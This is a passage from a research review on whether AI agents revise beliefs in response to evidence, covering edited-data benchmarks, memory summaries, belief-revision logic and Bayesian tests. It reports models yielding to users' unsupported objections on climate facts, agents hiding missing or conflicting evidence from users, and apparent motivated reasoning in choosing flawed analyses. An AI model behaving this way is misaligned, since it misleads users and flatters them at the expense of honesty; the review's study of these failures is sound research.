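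The researchers conclude that agents depend on raw records but often disregard summaries, even when summaries are all they have. In a system that stored only summaries, removing them lowered success on web tasks, but replacing them with irrelevant text or symbols made little difference. The agents seemed to benefit from having a block of text, regardless of its content.

Part of the explanation may be that the summaries weren't very useful. One printed example advises the agent to refine a search that keeps returning unrelated information, which a capable model would do anyway. The corrupted version keeps most of the words, so an agent could still follow it. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) likewise reports that agents can often benefit from individual past episodes but don't reliably turn them into reusable lessons. A better test of whether agents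 read their summaries would put a fact in them that the agents need and can't guess, such as the location of a website's hard-to-find refund page.

Summaries can also help on some tasks and hurt on others, leaving the overall success rate unchanged. Zhao, Wang and colleagues show several runs in which the agent failed because it followed a summary. In one, a user asked for the names and prices of a shop's Anker chargers. The agent searched, saw only unrelated products, and told the user it had found none, following a stored lesson about incomplete search results. Without the summaries, it found several, priced from $8.99 to $59.99.

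The evidence that agents depend on raw records is stronger, but it also varies with the task. On two sets of multi-step factual questions, altering either kind of memory changed Qwen3-32B's score by at most five points, probably because the model could answer from what it had learned in training.

### Invented market data

The mere presence of information might affect how an agent acts, even when its success doesn't depend on what its notes contain. *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* (Aggarwal, 2026) tested this with questions that nobody can reliably answer, such as whether a share price will be higher in ten trading days. The agent could give a forecast with a probability, ask for a web search, or decline because the outcome is unpredictable.

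Across 12 models and 40 questions, agents gave a forecast 6.5% of the time when they saw only the question, 14.8% when they also saw two past prices, and 54.0% when they saw a full panel of technical indicators. The rate was 3.5% when the panel was for a different asset, so the agents checked which asset the data described.

In a further experiment, Aggarwal replaced the numbers with figures for the same asset from other dates, adjusted so that the panel stayed consistent:

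| What the agent saw | Runs with a forecast |
|---|---|
| Short panel: price, recent change and two indicators | 24.5% |
| Full panel, real data | 37.6% |
| Full panel, six indicators from another date | 38.3% |
| Full panel, every number from another date | 36.8% |

(The paper sometimes describes the first row as "no panel", but its methods section lists the contents of a short one.)

The false panels had the same effect on these averages as the real one. The averages mostly reflect three Claude models, which gave forecasts in 1.4% of runs with the short panel and 40.3% with the full one, whether its numbers were real or entirely replaced. Of the other nine models, three gave a forecast nearly every time, four never did, and two responded weakly. One of the four that never gave a forecast mostly produced output the software couldn't read.

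Most of the forecasts were close to 50%, but Aggarwal treats every one as a failure to admit that the question is unanswerable. An agent that says 53% when a client asks for its best estimate hasn't claimed to know much. If only probabilities at least 15 points away from 50% count as failures, the failure rate with the full panel in the first experiment drops from 54.0% to 7.5%. The average distance from 50% rose only from 4.7 to 7.7 points as the evidence grew, although the prompt asked for a probability only when the agent chose to forecast.

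The forecasts were still slightly worse than always answering 50%, so the small departures from 50% made them less accurate. By Bayes' rule, a panel that is about equally likely before a price rise or a price fall shouldn't change the odds, and replacing its numbers with others shouldn't matter. The equal rates in the table therefore don't show whether the agents read the numbers. This is easier to test with data that determine the right answer, as in the edited datasets of the next section. The written reasoning suggests that the agents did read the numbers. One model justified its forecast by saying that Bitcoin was "in a confirmed downtrend" and cited its moving averages. Under Corral's rules, that trace would count as evidence informing a judgment, even though the indicators came from the wrong date.

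## Editing the data to see whether the answer follows

If an agent's answer depends on its data, changing the data to support a different answer should change the agent's answer. Zhang and Li (2026) tested this in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* by editing the datasets behind 18 biology questions. Claude agents answered 95% of the questions correctly with the original data and 83% with no data. They answered correctly and also responded to both missing evidence and evidence for another option in only 41% of cases.

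Planted solutions test whether an agent notices something useful, whereas edited data test whether its conclusion depends on the evidence it analyses. Some agents had good reason to distrust the edited data, and the answer format didn't let them say that the data were inconclusive, so the 41% doesn't mean that agents misused their evidence the rest of the time.

### Two agents with the same trace

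Suppose two agents each run a flame test, see green, write "green fits barium" and submit barium. One would have submitted strontium if the flame had been red, while the other would have submitted barium whatever the colour. Their traces are identical, so a grader who sees only those traces can't tell the agents apart.

Zhang and Li argue more generally that no scoring rule that uses only the trace, the answer and the answer key can establish that the answer depended on the data. For any trace and answer that an agent produces on some data, one can describe a second agent that produces the same trace and answer on those data but behaves differently on an altered version.

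The argument shows that a trace can't settle the question, but a trace can still be good evidence. The argument requires only that the second agent be possible, and such agents might be rare. If an agent computes the right quantity for every option and picks the highest, it probably would have picked another option had the numbers been different. Editing the data rules out the agent that always says barium, but it doesn't give certainty either, since an agent could respond properly to the edits researchers try and fail on others.

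### Three edited versions of each dataset

The questions come from BAISBench, a set of multiple-choice questions about published single-cell studies. These studies measure how active each gene is in thousands of individual cells. Of the 193 questions, Zhang and Li found 22 that could be answered with a single statistic computed from the supplied data. They dropped four because the data didn't support the official answer.

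For each remaining question, they fixed the statistic in advance and made three new versions of the data:

- The null version shuffles the order of cells and genes and renames identifiers, so the right answer stays the same.
- The withdrawn version removes the evidence for the answer, for example by deleting the gene in question.
- The reversed version makes the data support another option, for example by swapping the values of two genes.

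Zhang and Li then recomputed the statistic on every file to confirm that each edit had worked, so that they knew which response was correct. They also had to hide the edits. During development, one agent discovered a swap from an old file name inside a compressed file, and the data files contained summaries that predated the edits. They removed such clues by passing every version, including the original, through the same program. Earlier tests of this kind were less systematic. *scBench-Long* (Diks, Yang and colleagues, 2026) swapped two labels in a single task, and many models changed the result back to the expected biology or only partly followed the data.

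Let $a(D)$ be the agent's answer on data $D$, and let $E$, $E_w$ and $E_r$ be the original, withdrawn and reversed data. The official answer is $c^*$, and the reversed data support $c'$. Evidence-grounded accuracy is

$$\text{EGA} = P\big[\,a(E)=c^* \text{ and } \big(a(E_w)\neq a(E) \text{ or flag}(E_w)\big) \text{ and } a(E_r)=c'\,\big]$$

Here "flag" means the agent explicitly reports that the data don't support an answer. A stricter version of the measure gives no credit for changing the answer without a flag.

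### One question in every version

One question asks which of four genes served as the marker for endothelial cells, which line blood vessels, in human hamstring tendon. The options are PDGFRB, TRDN, PECAM1 and PAX7. The statistic is a gene's average activity in endothelial cells minus its average in all other cells, and PECAM1 has the highest value. Six agents answered the question in a total of 16 runs per version:

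| Version | Edit | Data support | Answers in 16 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | None | PECAM1 | 16 PECAM1 |
| Null | Order shuffled, identifiers renamed | PECAM1 | 16 PECAM1 |
| Withdrawn | PECAM1 deleted | No option | 16 PECAM1, of which 3 flagged the missing evidence |
| Reversed | PECAM1 and PAX7 values swapped | PAX7 | 5 PAX7, 11 PECAM1 |

Accuracy on the original data was 100%, but evidence-grounded accuracy was 3 in 16 (19%). All three successes came from Claude Haiku 4.5. Two runs of GPT-5.6-Terra followed the reversed data but didn't flag the deletion. On the withdrawn data, Claude Opus 5.5 wrote that PECAM1 was not in the gene list and chose it as "the only option left".

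That choice was reasonable, because the question is about which marker identified the cells in the study, and deleting a gene from the file doesn't change that. The other three genes are well-known markers of other cell types, so PECAM1 remains the best answer. But nothing in the run suggests that Opus needed the data to answer, so its correct answer is little evidence of how well it analyses data.

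### Results on the 18 questions

The Claude models ran in Claude Code and the GPT models in Codex CLI, three times on each version. Biomni, a scaffold for biomedical research, ran once with Claude Sonnet 5.

| Agent | Correct with data | Correct without data | Followed reversed data | Evidence-grounded accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98% | 85% | 59% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 89% | 52% | 31% |
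| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87% | 74% | 72% | 56% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 100% | 81% | 65% | 33% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 94% | 80% | 63% | 35% |
| Biomni with Sonnet 5 | 100% | not tested | 67% | 39% |

Random variation explains little of this. The Claude agents gave the same answer on the null version 98% of the time, as often as when they repeated a run.

Accuracy and evidence-grounded accuracy rank the agents in roughly opposite orders. Haiku is the least accurate but has the highest evidence-grounded accuracy, while Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol answer every question correctly and have the lowest. The rank correlation is −0.54, but with only six agents this could easily be chance. The estimates for individual models are also imprecise because they rest on only 18 questions. The 95% interval for how often a model follows reversed data is 39% to 80% for Opus and 52% to 91% for Haiku.

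Haiku's score may also be too high, because it often changed its answer on withdrawn data without flagging a problem. This counts as a response even though the data supported no other option. Under the stricter measure, every agent's score falls to between 17% and 28%, but the order stays inverted.

When the evidence was missing, the Claude agents flagged this in 35% of runs, and in 84% of those they gave the original answer anyway. Zhang and Li call this noticing without acting. But the agents had to choose an option, and there was no option for insufficient data. An agent that reported the gap and then gave its best guess had done all it could, and the flag counts as an acceptable response under evidence-grounded accuracy. The runs without a flag are more worrying, because a user would not learn from them that the evidence was missing.

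Zhang and Li repeated the test with an added option stating that the provided data are insufficient. The Claude agents never chose it on the original data, but they chose it in 57% of runs on withdrawn data. The share of benchmark credit they earned on withdrawn data fell from 77% to 31%. In one case, Sonnet 5 had found that the gene TMPRSS2 was missing and described its answer as a low-confidence extrapolation, but it abstained when the new option was available. So the forced choice explains much, but not all, of the apparent failure to respond to missing evidence.

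An experiment by Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science*, supports the same conclusion. They had GPT-5.2-Codex answer yes-or-no questions about 11 datasets on a scale from 0 to 100, then shuffled each column separately to destroy any relationships between columns. On five datasets, the agent leaned towards "yes" with the real data and gave clearly different answers with the shuffled data. On a sixth, it also leaned towards "yes" with the real data, but those answers overlapped too much with its answers for the shuffled data. On the other five, it leaned towards "no" even with the real data. On this scale, an agent can respond to the loss of evidence by moving towards "no", which BAISBench's answer options don't allow.

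Reversed data are a better test for multiple-choice questions because they do support one of the options. The Claude agents chose that option in 61% of runs and kept the original answer in 30%.

### Hiding the gene names

An agent might keep the original answer because it can't analyse the data or because it already thinks it knows the answer. To separate these explanations, Zhang and Li replaced every gene name in ten of the questions about genes with a meaningless code, both in the data and in the text. The numbers stayed the same, so an agent could still work out the answer but could no longer remember it.

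| Claude agents, ten gene questions | Real names | Codes |
|---|---|---|
| Correct without data | 87% | 27% |
| Correct with data | 94% | 91% |
| Followed reversed data | 58% | 93% |
| Evidence-grounded accuracy | 39% | 69% |

Both GPT models changed in the same way. So the agents could do the analysis, but something about the familiar names kept them from following it. With the artificial organisms of Gogleva and colleagues, by contrast, models often couldn't work out what a hypothesis predicted.

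If prior knowledge keeps agents from following reversed data, they should follow it less often on questions they can answer without data. But they followed it 62% of the time after a correct no-data answer and 57% of the time after a wrong one. However, only three questions were hard to answer without data. The agents always followed the reversal on two of them and never on the third, so a second analysis is also defensible. The experiment with codes is much stronger evidence because it compares the same questions with and without the names.

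Codes helped less with withdrawn data, where the agents still earned 52% of the credit, down from 79%. They typically checked the three remaining genes, found that none fitted, and chose the missing one. This is a sound inference from the data if one of the four options must be right. Deleting a gene removes the evidence for it but leaves the evidence against the other options, so a withdrawn version can still contain enough information to answer.

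The codes also removed any reason to distrust the reversed data. An agent that has never heard of gene G21386 has no reason to think its values belong to another gene. The rise from 58% to 93% shows that prior knowledge affected the answers, but not that the agents were wrong to rely on it.

### When an agent should distrust its data

A scientist who sees data that contradict settled biology should suspect an error in the data before doubting the biology. RHO is the gene for the light-sensitive protein in the retina's rod cells, and in one reversed dataset Zhang and Li moved its activity values from rods to cones. Sonnet 5 found RHO highest in cones, correctly wrote that the column looked mis-annotated, and answered "rods" from known biology.

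Suppose one file in a thousand has mislabelled genes and the chance that the textbooks are wrong about RHO is one in a million. Either error would produce what Sonnet saw, so a mislabelled file is a thousand times more likely. By Bayes' rule, Sonnet should have kept its answer and reported the conflict, which it did. The run still counts as a failure under evidence-grounded accuracy.

Zhang and Li accept that treating a surprising measurement as an error can be good practice, but object that the agents did so only when the data contradicted the expected answer. This is partly justified, since surprising results deserve more suspicion than expected ones. Their better objection is that in most runs that kept the original answer, the agent never mentioned a conflict. An agent that judges the data suspect after weighing them should tell its user. The agents did give some warning, since they reported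 that the data fully supported their answer in only 13% of these runs, compared with 84% of the runs that followed the reversal.

Distrust also can't explain a failure to follow reversals that look biologically ordinary, such as a change in which cell type is most common in a sample. The Claude agents followed these 67% of the time, only slightly more than the 61% for all reversals. But the 67% comes from seven questions, two of which allow a second defensible analysis. Without those two, the agents followed 80% of the ordinary reversals, with every failure coming from one question, compared with 58% of the reversals that involved genes. Five questions are too few to be conclusive, but this is roughly the pattern one would expect if the agents were more suspicious of stranger data.

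Distrust becomes a fault when it leads an agent to analyse the data badly. Yang (2026), in *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents*, tested for this by keeping the numbers the same and changing what they described. In one dataset of 20,000 invented health records, an exposure multiplied the odds of throat cancer by about 1.8 to 1.9. Some agents learned that the exposure was alcohol, and others that it was COVID-19 vaccination. An agent could make the estimated effect shrink or vanish by adjusting for medical visits and medication that came after the exposure, which is a mistake because the exposure may have caused those visits and that medication.

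Claude Opus 4.8 preferred an analysis with this mistake in 66% of the vaccine runs and 6% of the alcohol runs. GLM-5.2 did so in 72% and 40%. Yang also made a dataset in which the exposure did nothing and the same mistake produced a false effect. With that dataset, GLM-5.2 preferred the mistaken analysis in 20% of alcohol runs and no vaccine runs, while Opus 4.8 never preferred it. GPT-5.6 Sol avoided the mistaken analysis throughout.

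An analyst may reasonably doubt that vaccines cause throat cancer even if one dataset suggests they do. That doubt is a reason to report the estimate and explain why it is probably wrong, not to choose a worse method because it gives the expected number. Yang considers the evidence for such motivated reasoning suggestive. It is clearest for GLM-5.2, whose preference reversed when the same mistake favoured the opposite conclusion. A user can learn more from Sonnet's note about the RHO column than from an analysis that hides the conflict.

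### Scores that reward the original answer

BAISBench's scoring compares answers with a fixed key, so on reversed data it gives full marks to an agent that ignores the change and none to one that follows it. Zhang and Li measure this as the probability that a run that follows the reversal outscores one that doesn't, counting ties as half. A good evaluator would be near 100%, but BAISBench's scoring reaches only 11%. This is unsurprising, because the key wasn't designed for edited data.

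Language models did no better as judges, which is more surprising because they could read a condensed version of the trace. Claude Opus 5.5 reached 12% and GPT-5.6-Sol 10%. The judges had the original key and didn't know about the edits, so they had some reason to trust the key. But they gave decent grades to work that plainly didn't support its conclusion. In one run on reversed data, an agent found that the gene HES1 was barely active in the relevant cells but chose it anyway by ruling out the other options. The Opus judge gave this run 6 out of 10.

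Zhang and Li then told the judges to give a low score to any answer that the agent's own analysis didn't support, even if it matched the key. On the same runs, the Opus judge's figure rose from 12% to 83% and the GPT judge's from 10% to 73%. The grade for the HES1 run fell to 3. The new prompt is only a partial fix, because the judges still gave some credit for original answers on withdrawn data. The "insufficient data" option works well for withdrawn data but hardly changes the results on reversed data. Agents chose it in only 6% of the reversed-data runs, which is appropriate because reversed data are sufficient to support an answer.

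A strict answer key can also hide that an agent is following its data. Zhang and Li used four synthetic problems from another benchmark, GeneBench-Pro, where models have little prior knowledge to rely on. In one, the agent had to estimate how much the strength of a DNA loop differed between cases and controls. Opus 5.5 estimated 1.87, and after the researchers swapped the two groups, it estimated −1.87. The true values were 2.40 and −2.40, so it scored zero both times, as it would have if it had ignored the swap. Across the four problems, the Claude agents' answers changed in the right way 53% of the time. Two runs on identical data agreed only 47% of the time, so imprecise analysis seems to have limited the agents more than any tendency to ignore the data did.

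### Shuffled results in a series of experiments

Researchers can apply the same idea to agents that choose experiments. Gupta, Hartford and Liu (2025), in *LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains*, had models look for genes that affect a given trait of a cell when switched off. In each of five rounds, the model picked 128 genes from more than 18,000 and then saw the results. In a control condition, Gupta and colleagues shuffled the results among the genes, so that the feedback looked normal but was useless. These are the average numbers of genes found, over five datasets:

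| Model | Real results | Shuffled results |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.5 | 39.1 |
| Qwen-2-7B | 27.8 | 30.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 53.1 | 54.1 |

Picking genes at random finds about 30. The two small models did little or no better than that, so shuffling could not have lowered their scores much. The result for Claude 3.5 Sonnet is more informative, because it found far more genes than chance and did just as well with false results. Its success must have come mainly from what it already knew about genes. The real results did contain useful information, since on one dataset a standard statistical method that used Llama's own numerical representations of the genes found 148, compared with Llama's 39.

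Newer models do use such results. Wainrib, Bodinier and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Scientist Agents Learn from Lab-in-the-Loop Feedback?*, ran a similar test on images of cells, with ten rounds of 100 genes. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 29.3 genes when given real results, 20.4 when given none and 18.4 when given shuffled results. The older Sonnet 4.5 found 21.8 when given real results and 20.1 when given none, a difference that could be due to chance.

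Sonnet 4.5 may have learned more from the results than its score shows. When it had feedback, 45% of the genes it proposed weren't in the available set, compared with 9% for Sonnet 4.6. The scaffold replaced these with randomly chosen genes. A model that interprets its results correctly can still look insensitive to them if it can't carry out the next step. The scaffold also made learning easier by listing the most common prefixes in the successful genes' names, which points to related genes, so the gain from feedback comes from the model and scaffold together.

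*Biology-in-the-loop* (2026) tested models from several companies on 20 gene screens and hid the results instead of shuffling them. Every language model did worse without the results, although a small specialised model trained on past screens gained much more from seeing them. Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*, report that current models overreact to new results when they choose experiments. Gupta and colleagues' finding therefore holds for the models they tested, but not for language models in general.

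## Contradicting a model with premises, documents and user objections

Researchers can also test belief revision without tools, by telling a model something that contradicts what it believes and checking its next answer. The model doesn't have to find the evidence, and the relevance of the evidence is usually obvious. In these tests, models readily accept contradicting claims, including many that give them no good reason to revise their answers.

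### Rational revision without probabilities

Logicians have a standard theory of rational belief change, called AGM after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. It has no probabilities, so a person either holds a belief or doesn't. Let $K$ be everything the person believes, including whatever follows from those beliefs. $K + \alpha$ is that set with a new statement $\alpha$ added, along with everything that then follows, and $K \star \alpha$ is the set after a rational revision by $\alpha$.

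Suppose Ann believes that a bakery opens every weekday and that today is Monday, so she expects to find it open. Three of the theory's postulates, as *System of Spheres-based Two Level Credibility-limited Revisions* (2023) lists them, apply to her like this:

| Postulate | Formal version | Ann's case |
|---|---|---|
| Success | $\alpha \in K \star \alpha$ | She learns that the bakery is shut, so she now believes it is shut. |
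| Consistency | If $\alpha$ is consistent, so is $K \star \alpha$ | She has to give up the opening hours or the date, since she can't keep both. |
| Vacuity | If $\lnot\alpha \notin K$, then $K + \alpha \subseteq K \star \alpha$ | She learns instead that the bakery sells stamps. Nothing she believes rules this out, so she adds it and keeps the rest. |

The success postulate requires Ann to believe whatever she is told. *From Doyle to AGM* (2026), a survey of the field, describes how this deference to new information led logicians to develop versions of the theory without it. For an agent, the postulate is harmless or unreasonable depending on what counts as the new information. An agent that sees a red flame should believe that the flame looked red, but if the wire loop was dirty, it needn't believe that the sample contains strontium.

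*AGM-Bench* (2026) tests seven models, including OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, on 2,400 artificial reasoning problems based on these and other postulates. All seven satisfied Success and Consistency at high rates but systematically violated Inclusion, which forbids adding beliefs that don't follow from the old ones and the new information. For example, a model would violate Inclusion if it was told about the stamps and added the belief that the bakery is a post office. Inclusion rules nothing out when the new information contradicts the old beliefs, because anything follows from a contradiction. The models also often gave up beliefs unrelated to the new information, as if Ann had begun to doubt the bus timetable after finding the bakery shut.

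The models did worse when the problems required several revisions in a row. They kept information that a later statement had retracted and dropped beliefs that the statement didn't affect. The reasoning models were better than ordinary chat models at a single revision, but their performance declined faster over a series of revisions. Both named reasoning models date from early 2025, so newer ones may do better.

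The correct revision also depends on how one reads the premises. *Belief Revision* (2024) introduced problems in which an added premise weakens an earlier conclusion without contradicting it, and found that about 30 models generally struggled to revise when they should. In Ann's case, the added premise might be "if the baker is well, the bakery is open". People who hear this tend to withdraw the conclusion that the bakery is open, because it reminds them that the first rule has exceptions. But the new premise is consistent with everything Ann believes, so under Vacuity she should keep the conclusion. A model that treats every rule as strict would therefore satisfy AGM and fail on these problems.

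### Documents that contradict what the model learned

A document can be wrong, so a model that reads one has to weigh it against what it learned in training. In *Accurate but Not Humble*, Sun, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) first asked each model factual questions without any documents, once in free form and once as multiple choice, and kept the questions on which its two answers agreed. They then asked it those questions again with two passages that gave contradictory answers and, for comparison, with two passages that both supported the true answer.

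Accuracy was between 39% and 65% with agreeing passages and between 3% and 7% with contradictory ones. The second range is surprisingly low, since picking a passage at random would score about 50% if one of the two was right. The scoring method is probably part of the reason. It matched the agent's words against a reference answer, and GPT-5 scored only 58% even when both passages stated the truth. An agent that replied "the sources disagree" could easily have got no credit.

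Sun and colleagues also wanted to know whether agents admit such conflicts, so they ran them on three benchmarks that require web searches, using questions on which the model was confident and wrong. They measured three things:

- **Identify:** whether the agent recognised a conflict or a gap in its knowledge before its final message.
- **Solve:** whether it then made a new tool call and finished the run properly.
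- **Escalate:** among wrong answers, the share in which the final message acknowledged any uncertainty.

The agents with the highest accuracy were the least likely to escalate. On a curve the researchers fitted to the results, the escalation rate fell from about 38% at low accuracy to under 10% at high accuracy. Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored 90% on Identify on one benchmark, where flagging every question would score 67% if half of them involved a conflict. Yet when its answer was wrong, it often gave no warning. This resembles the runs on withdrawn data in which agents noticed a gap and kept their answer, except that here the agent didn't tell the user about the gap.

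A short prompt addition asking the model to name unresolved conflicts raised GPT-5's Escalate rate on one benchmark from 1.6% to 60.7%. This doesn't show that GPT-5 got better at knowing when it was wrong. The rate excludes correct answers, so an agent that added "I may be mistaken" to every answer would score 100%.

### Objections that contain no evidence

In November 2026, UNESCO and University College London presented the report *Can We Trust AI on Climate?* at the COP31 climate conference. *AI gets climate science right* (2026), a UN news story republished by Global Issues, says the researchers took climate questions that 15 models had answered correctly and disputed the answers, first by simply disagreeing, then by claiming expertise, and finally by presenting fabricated evidence. Every model gave in, and some endorsed the claim that carbon dioxide is not the main driver of climate change.

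Press accounts differ on how quickly this happened. Hindustan Times' *Most AI models abandon climate facts at 1st sign of user pushback* reports that models moved away from correct facts eight times out of ten when users mildly disagreed. Global Issues makes the much weaker claim that eight in ten of the answers that changed did so at the first objection, which is almost certainly the correct version. IBTimes UK's *All 15 AI Models Eventually Agreed with False Climate Claims* reports that accuracy fell by a total of 31 to 35 percentage points, from around 90%. If eight in ten of those losses came at the first objection, that objection overturned roughly 25% to 30% of the correct answers.

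That is still far too many. "I don't think that's right" is a reason to check one's answer, but it is very weak evidence about the climate. Even if users were twice as likely to object to a wrong answer as to a right one, a model that was 99% sure should still be 98% sure after the objection. The later stages are harder to judge, because a model that can't look up a citation may reasonably lose some confidence when a user produces one. The total fall in accuracy therefore combines yielding to objections that came with no evidence and believing false evidence.

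Because the researchers disputed only correct answers, a model that never changed its answer would have got a perfect score. The Success postulate has the opposite bias, since a model can satisfy it by accepting every claim it is given.

### What conversation and reading do

Models also change their positions when nobody contradicts them directly. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked a model the same questions before and after it had a conversation or read some text. The conversations were about moral dilemmas and whether to comply with unsafe requests, while the reading was about politics and was up to 80,000 words long. They also tested behaviour by giving the model a task in which its choice of tool implied a position. For instance, a model that supported a ban on single-use plastics might have to choose between kinds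 of cutlery.

The figures are the share of positions that changed, first as stated and then in behaviour:

| Model | Debate | Being persuaded | Reading | Web research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55% / 41% | 73% / 43% | 14% / 10% | 2% / 10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 25% / 40% | 27% / 38% | 18% / 18% | 11% / 15% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44% / 24% | 38% / 25% | 12% / 9% | 10% / 8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24% / 18% | 24% / 19% | 7% / 16% | 5% / 11% |

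Conversation changed more positions than reading did, but the topics differed, so it isn't clear that conversation is the stronger influence. After a debate, GPT-5's and Claude's behaviour shifted about equally, but GPT-5's statements shifted more than its behaviour, while Claude's statements shifted less than its behaviour. Asking the models only what they thought would therefore have made GPT-5 seem far more changeable than Claude.

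A moral dilemma has no agreed correct answer, so a changed position isn't necessarily a mistake. The change should be judged by whether the model had a reason for it. GPT-5 changed 73% of its stated positions when its opponent relied on relevant facts, and between 61% and 66% when the opponent appealed to values, social norms, empathy or the views of prominent people. Facts helped, but the other appeals seem to have had most of the same effect.

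Geng and colleagues tested whether a text's information mattered by removing the sentences most relevant to each question. In a small test with three conservative books, Grok 4 changed its answer 90% of the time after reading the full text, and just as often when 200 relevant sentences were missing. With three progressive books, the rate fell from 70% to 53%. They conclude that the general framing of a text drives most of the shift. But a long book that argues for one side will make its case in more than 200 sentences. Also, ten relevant sentences alone changed 77% of Grok 4's answers on the conservative side. An equally long book on an unrelated subject would have been a better comparison, because any change after reading it couldn't come from relevant information.

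### Subtracting the changes that happen anyway

*BeliefShift* (Myakala, Agrawal and Manche, 2026) uses a comparison of this kind in a score, but it measures whether a model keeps track of a user's beliefs, not whether the model revises its own. The data follow simulated users through 10 to 50 conversations about health, politics, personal values and products. After each conversation, the model estimates the user's position on several scales from −1 to 1. In some conversations, the user meets new evidence and changes position. In others, the conversation pushes in some direction but contains no new evidence.

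Two of the measures concern evidence. Belief revision accuracy applies to conversations with new evidence. If the user's true position moves from $b_{t-1}$ to $b_t$ and the model's estimate is $\hat{b}_t$, it is the average of

$$1 - \frac{\lVert \hat{b}_t - b_t \rVert}{\lVert b_{t-1} - b_t \rVert}$$

(with a small constant in the denominator to avoid dividing by zero). A perfect estimate scores 1, and a model that stays at the user's old position scores 0. The evidence sensitivity index is

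$$\text{ESI} = P(\text{update} \mid \text{evidence}) - P(\text{update} \mid \text{no evidence})$$

where an update is any movement of the estimate by more than 0.15. A model that updates after every conversation scores 0, as does one that never updates.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest index, 0.63, when it could retrieve earlier conversations. GPT-4o scored 0.42 and the small Llama 3 8B 0.19. GPT-4o was better than Claude at following real changes (0.83 against 0.74) but worse on a third measure, resistance to drift (0.61 against 0.81). Across the seven models tested, these two scores tend to rise together, with a correlation of about 0.5, because the weaker models are worse at both. The table in Myakala and colleagues' paper therefore doesn't support their claim that all seven models show a trade-off between the two.

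The drift measure is also flawed. It checks whether the model's estimate moves in the same direction as the user's true position, but it is applied to conversations where that position should not change. If the position stays fixed, the published formula gives every model a perfect score, and if it shifts slightly, the formula lowers the score of a model that follows the change. The evidence sensitivity index avoids this problem, but another team still needs to replicate the results. The same team built the dataset and tested the models, a language model wrote 60% of the dialogues, and all the models tested are now old.

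The subtraction works equally well for a model's own beliefs. A researcher can give a model an objection that contains a relevant fact, and in separate runs an objection of the same length, tone and claimed authority that contains none. Suppose a model has identified an ion as barium. These figures are invented:

| Share of runs in which the answer changes | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| "I disagree. A repeat test gave a red flame." | 70% | 45% |
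| "I disagree. I have looked at this again." | 60% | 5% |
| Difference | 10 points | 40 points |

When given the evidence, Model A changes its answer more often than Model B, but it would have changed most of those answers without it. Only the difference between the rates with and without the evidence counts as evidence uptake. Without the second row, a reader would conclude that A is more open to evidence than B, and the transcripts alone wouldn't correct this impression. *Belief Engine* (Yang, Flechtner and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in simulated debates, where an agent may seem to have accepted an argument when it has only echoed its partner.

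The test should also include answers that are initially wrong. An empty objection to a wrong answer may lead a model to the right one, which raises its accuracy without showing that it used any evidence. Some runs should also contain true but irrelevant facts because, as *When Should Models Change Their Minds?* (2026) points out, some information should not change a model's beliefs.

### From direct contradiction to agents with tools

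An agent that gathers its own evidence has to notice a result and work out what it implies before it can revise a belief. Tests that supply the contradiction mostly skip those steps, so they can show only whether a model can revise once those steps have been done for it. Models usually can, judging by the high Success rates in AGM-Bench and the finding by Gogleva and colleagues that models readily switched hypotheses once they could see what each one predicted. A general inability to accept contradiction is therefore unlikely to be the reason an agent with tools sticks to a refuted hypothesis.

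The rates from user objections don't carry over to tool results. Training that rewards agreeable answers encourages a model to defer to a person, but that incentive is absent when the evidence comes from a flame test. The same model could abandon a correct climate fact because a user objected and then ignore a red flame. The experiments by Zhao, Liu and colleagues with misleading clues point the same way, since changing how the prompt introduced a clue changed how many answers it overturned.

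The findings on repeated revision may be the most relevant to agents, which have to revise many times in a long run. An agent that keeps using a retracted premise could drop a hypothesis at step 10 and rely on it at step 20. Sun and colleagues may have seen something similar. In runs that ended with a wrong answer, agents mentioned the right answer most often in the first tenth. Some of those agents may have found the answer and then lost it, but others may only have listed it as one candidate among many, and counting mentions doesn't distinguish these cases.

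## Comparing a model's probabilities with Bayes' rule

Counting changed answers shows that a model changed its beliefs, but not whether it changed them too much or too little. Measuring that requires the model's probabilities and a standard to compare them with. In artificial settings, researchers can calculate the right probability from Bayes' rule. In other settings the likelihoods are unknown, so researchers check for a pattern that a rational agent's beliefs follow whatever the evidence is. These methods have led to a dispute. One group found that language models entrench their beliefs and another found that they overreact to evidence, but the two groups were largely measuring different things.

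### Why a rational agent can't predict its next update

Suppose an agent is 80% sure that an ion is barium and expects the next flame test to leave it 90% sure. If it has good grounds for expecting that, it should be 90% sure already. A rational agent's belief after a test must therefore equal, on average, its belief before the test. The agent may know that a small rise is more likely than a large fall, but the possible rises and falls, weighted by their probabilities, cancel out. Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a martingale.

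An agent that misjudges the strength of evidence breaks this rule. The usual measure of strength is the weight of evidence, which is the change in the logarithm of the odds. If a belief moves from $b$ to $b'$, its weight in decibans is

$$w = 10\log_{10}\frac{b'/(1-b')}{b/(1-b)}$$

In the invented flame test, a red flame is ten times as likely if the ion isn't barium as if it is, so seeing one should change the agent's log odds of barium by −10 decibans, whatever it believed beforehand. An agent that starts at 80% should therefore fall to 29%. Falling to 4% would be an update of −20 decibans, twice the correct size, and falling only to 56% would be half the correct size.

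Now suppose an agent makes the same mistake with every result. The last column averages the three outcomes according to how often each flame should appear:

| Weight the agent gives to evidence | Red | No distinct colour | Green | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the proper weight | 56% | 79% | 95% | 83% |
| The proper weight | 29% | 77% | 99% | 80% |
| Twice the proper weight | 4% | 74% | over 99% | 76% |

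A single run doesn't reveal either mistake, since all three agents move in the same direction after each flame. Over many runs, the agent that underweights evidence drifts away from 50%, and the agent that overweights it drifts back towards 50%.

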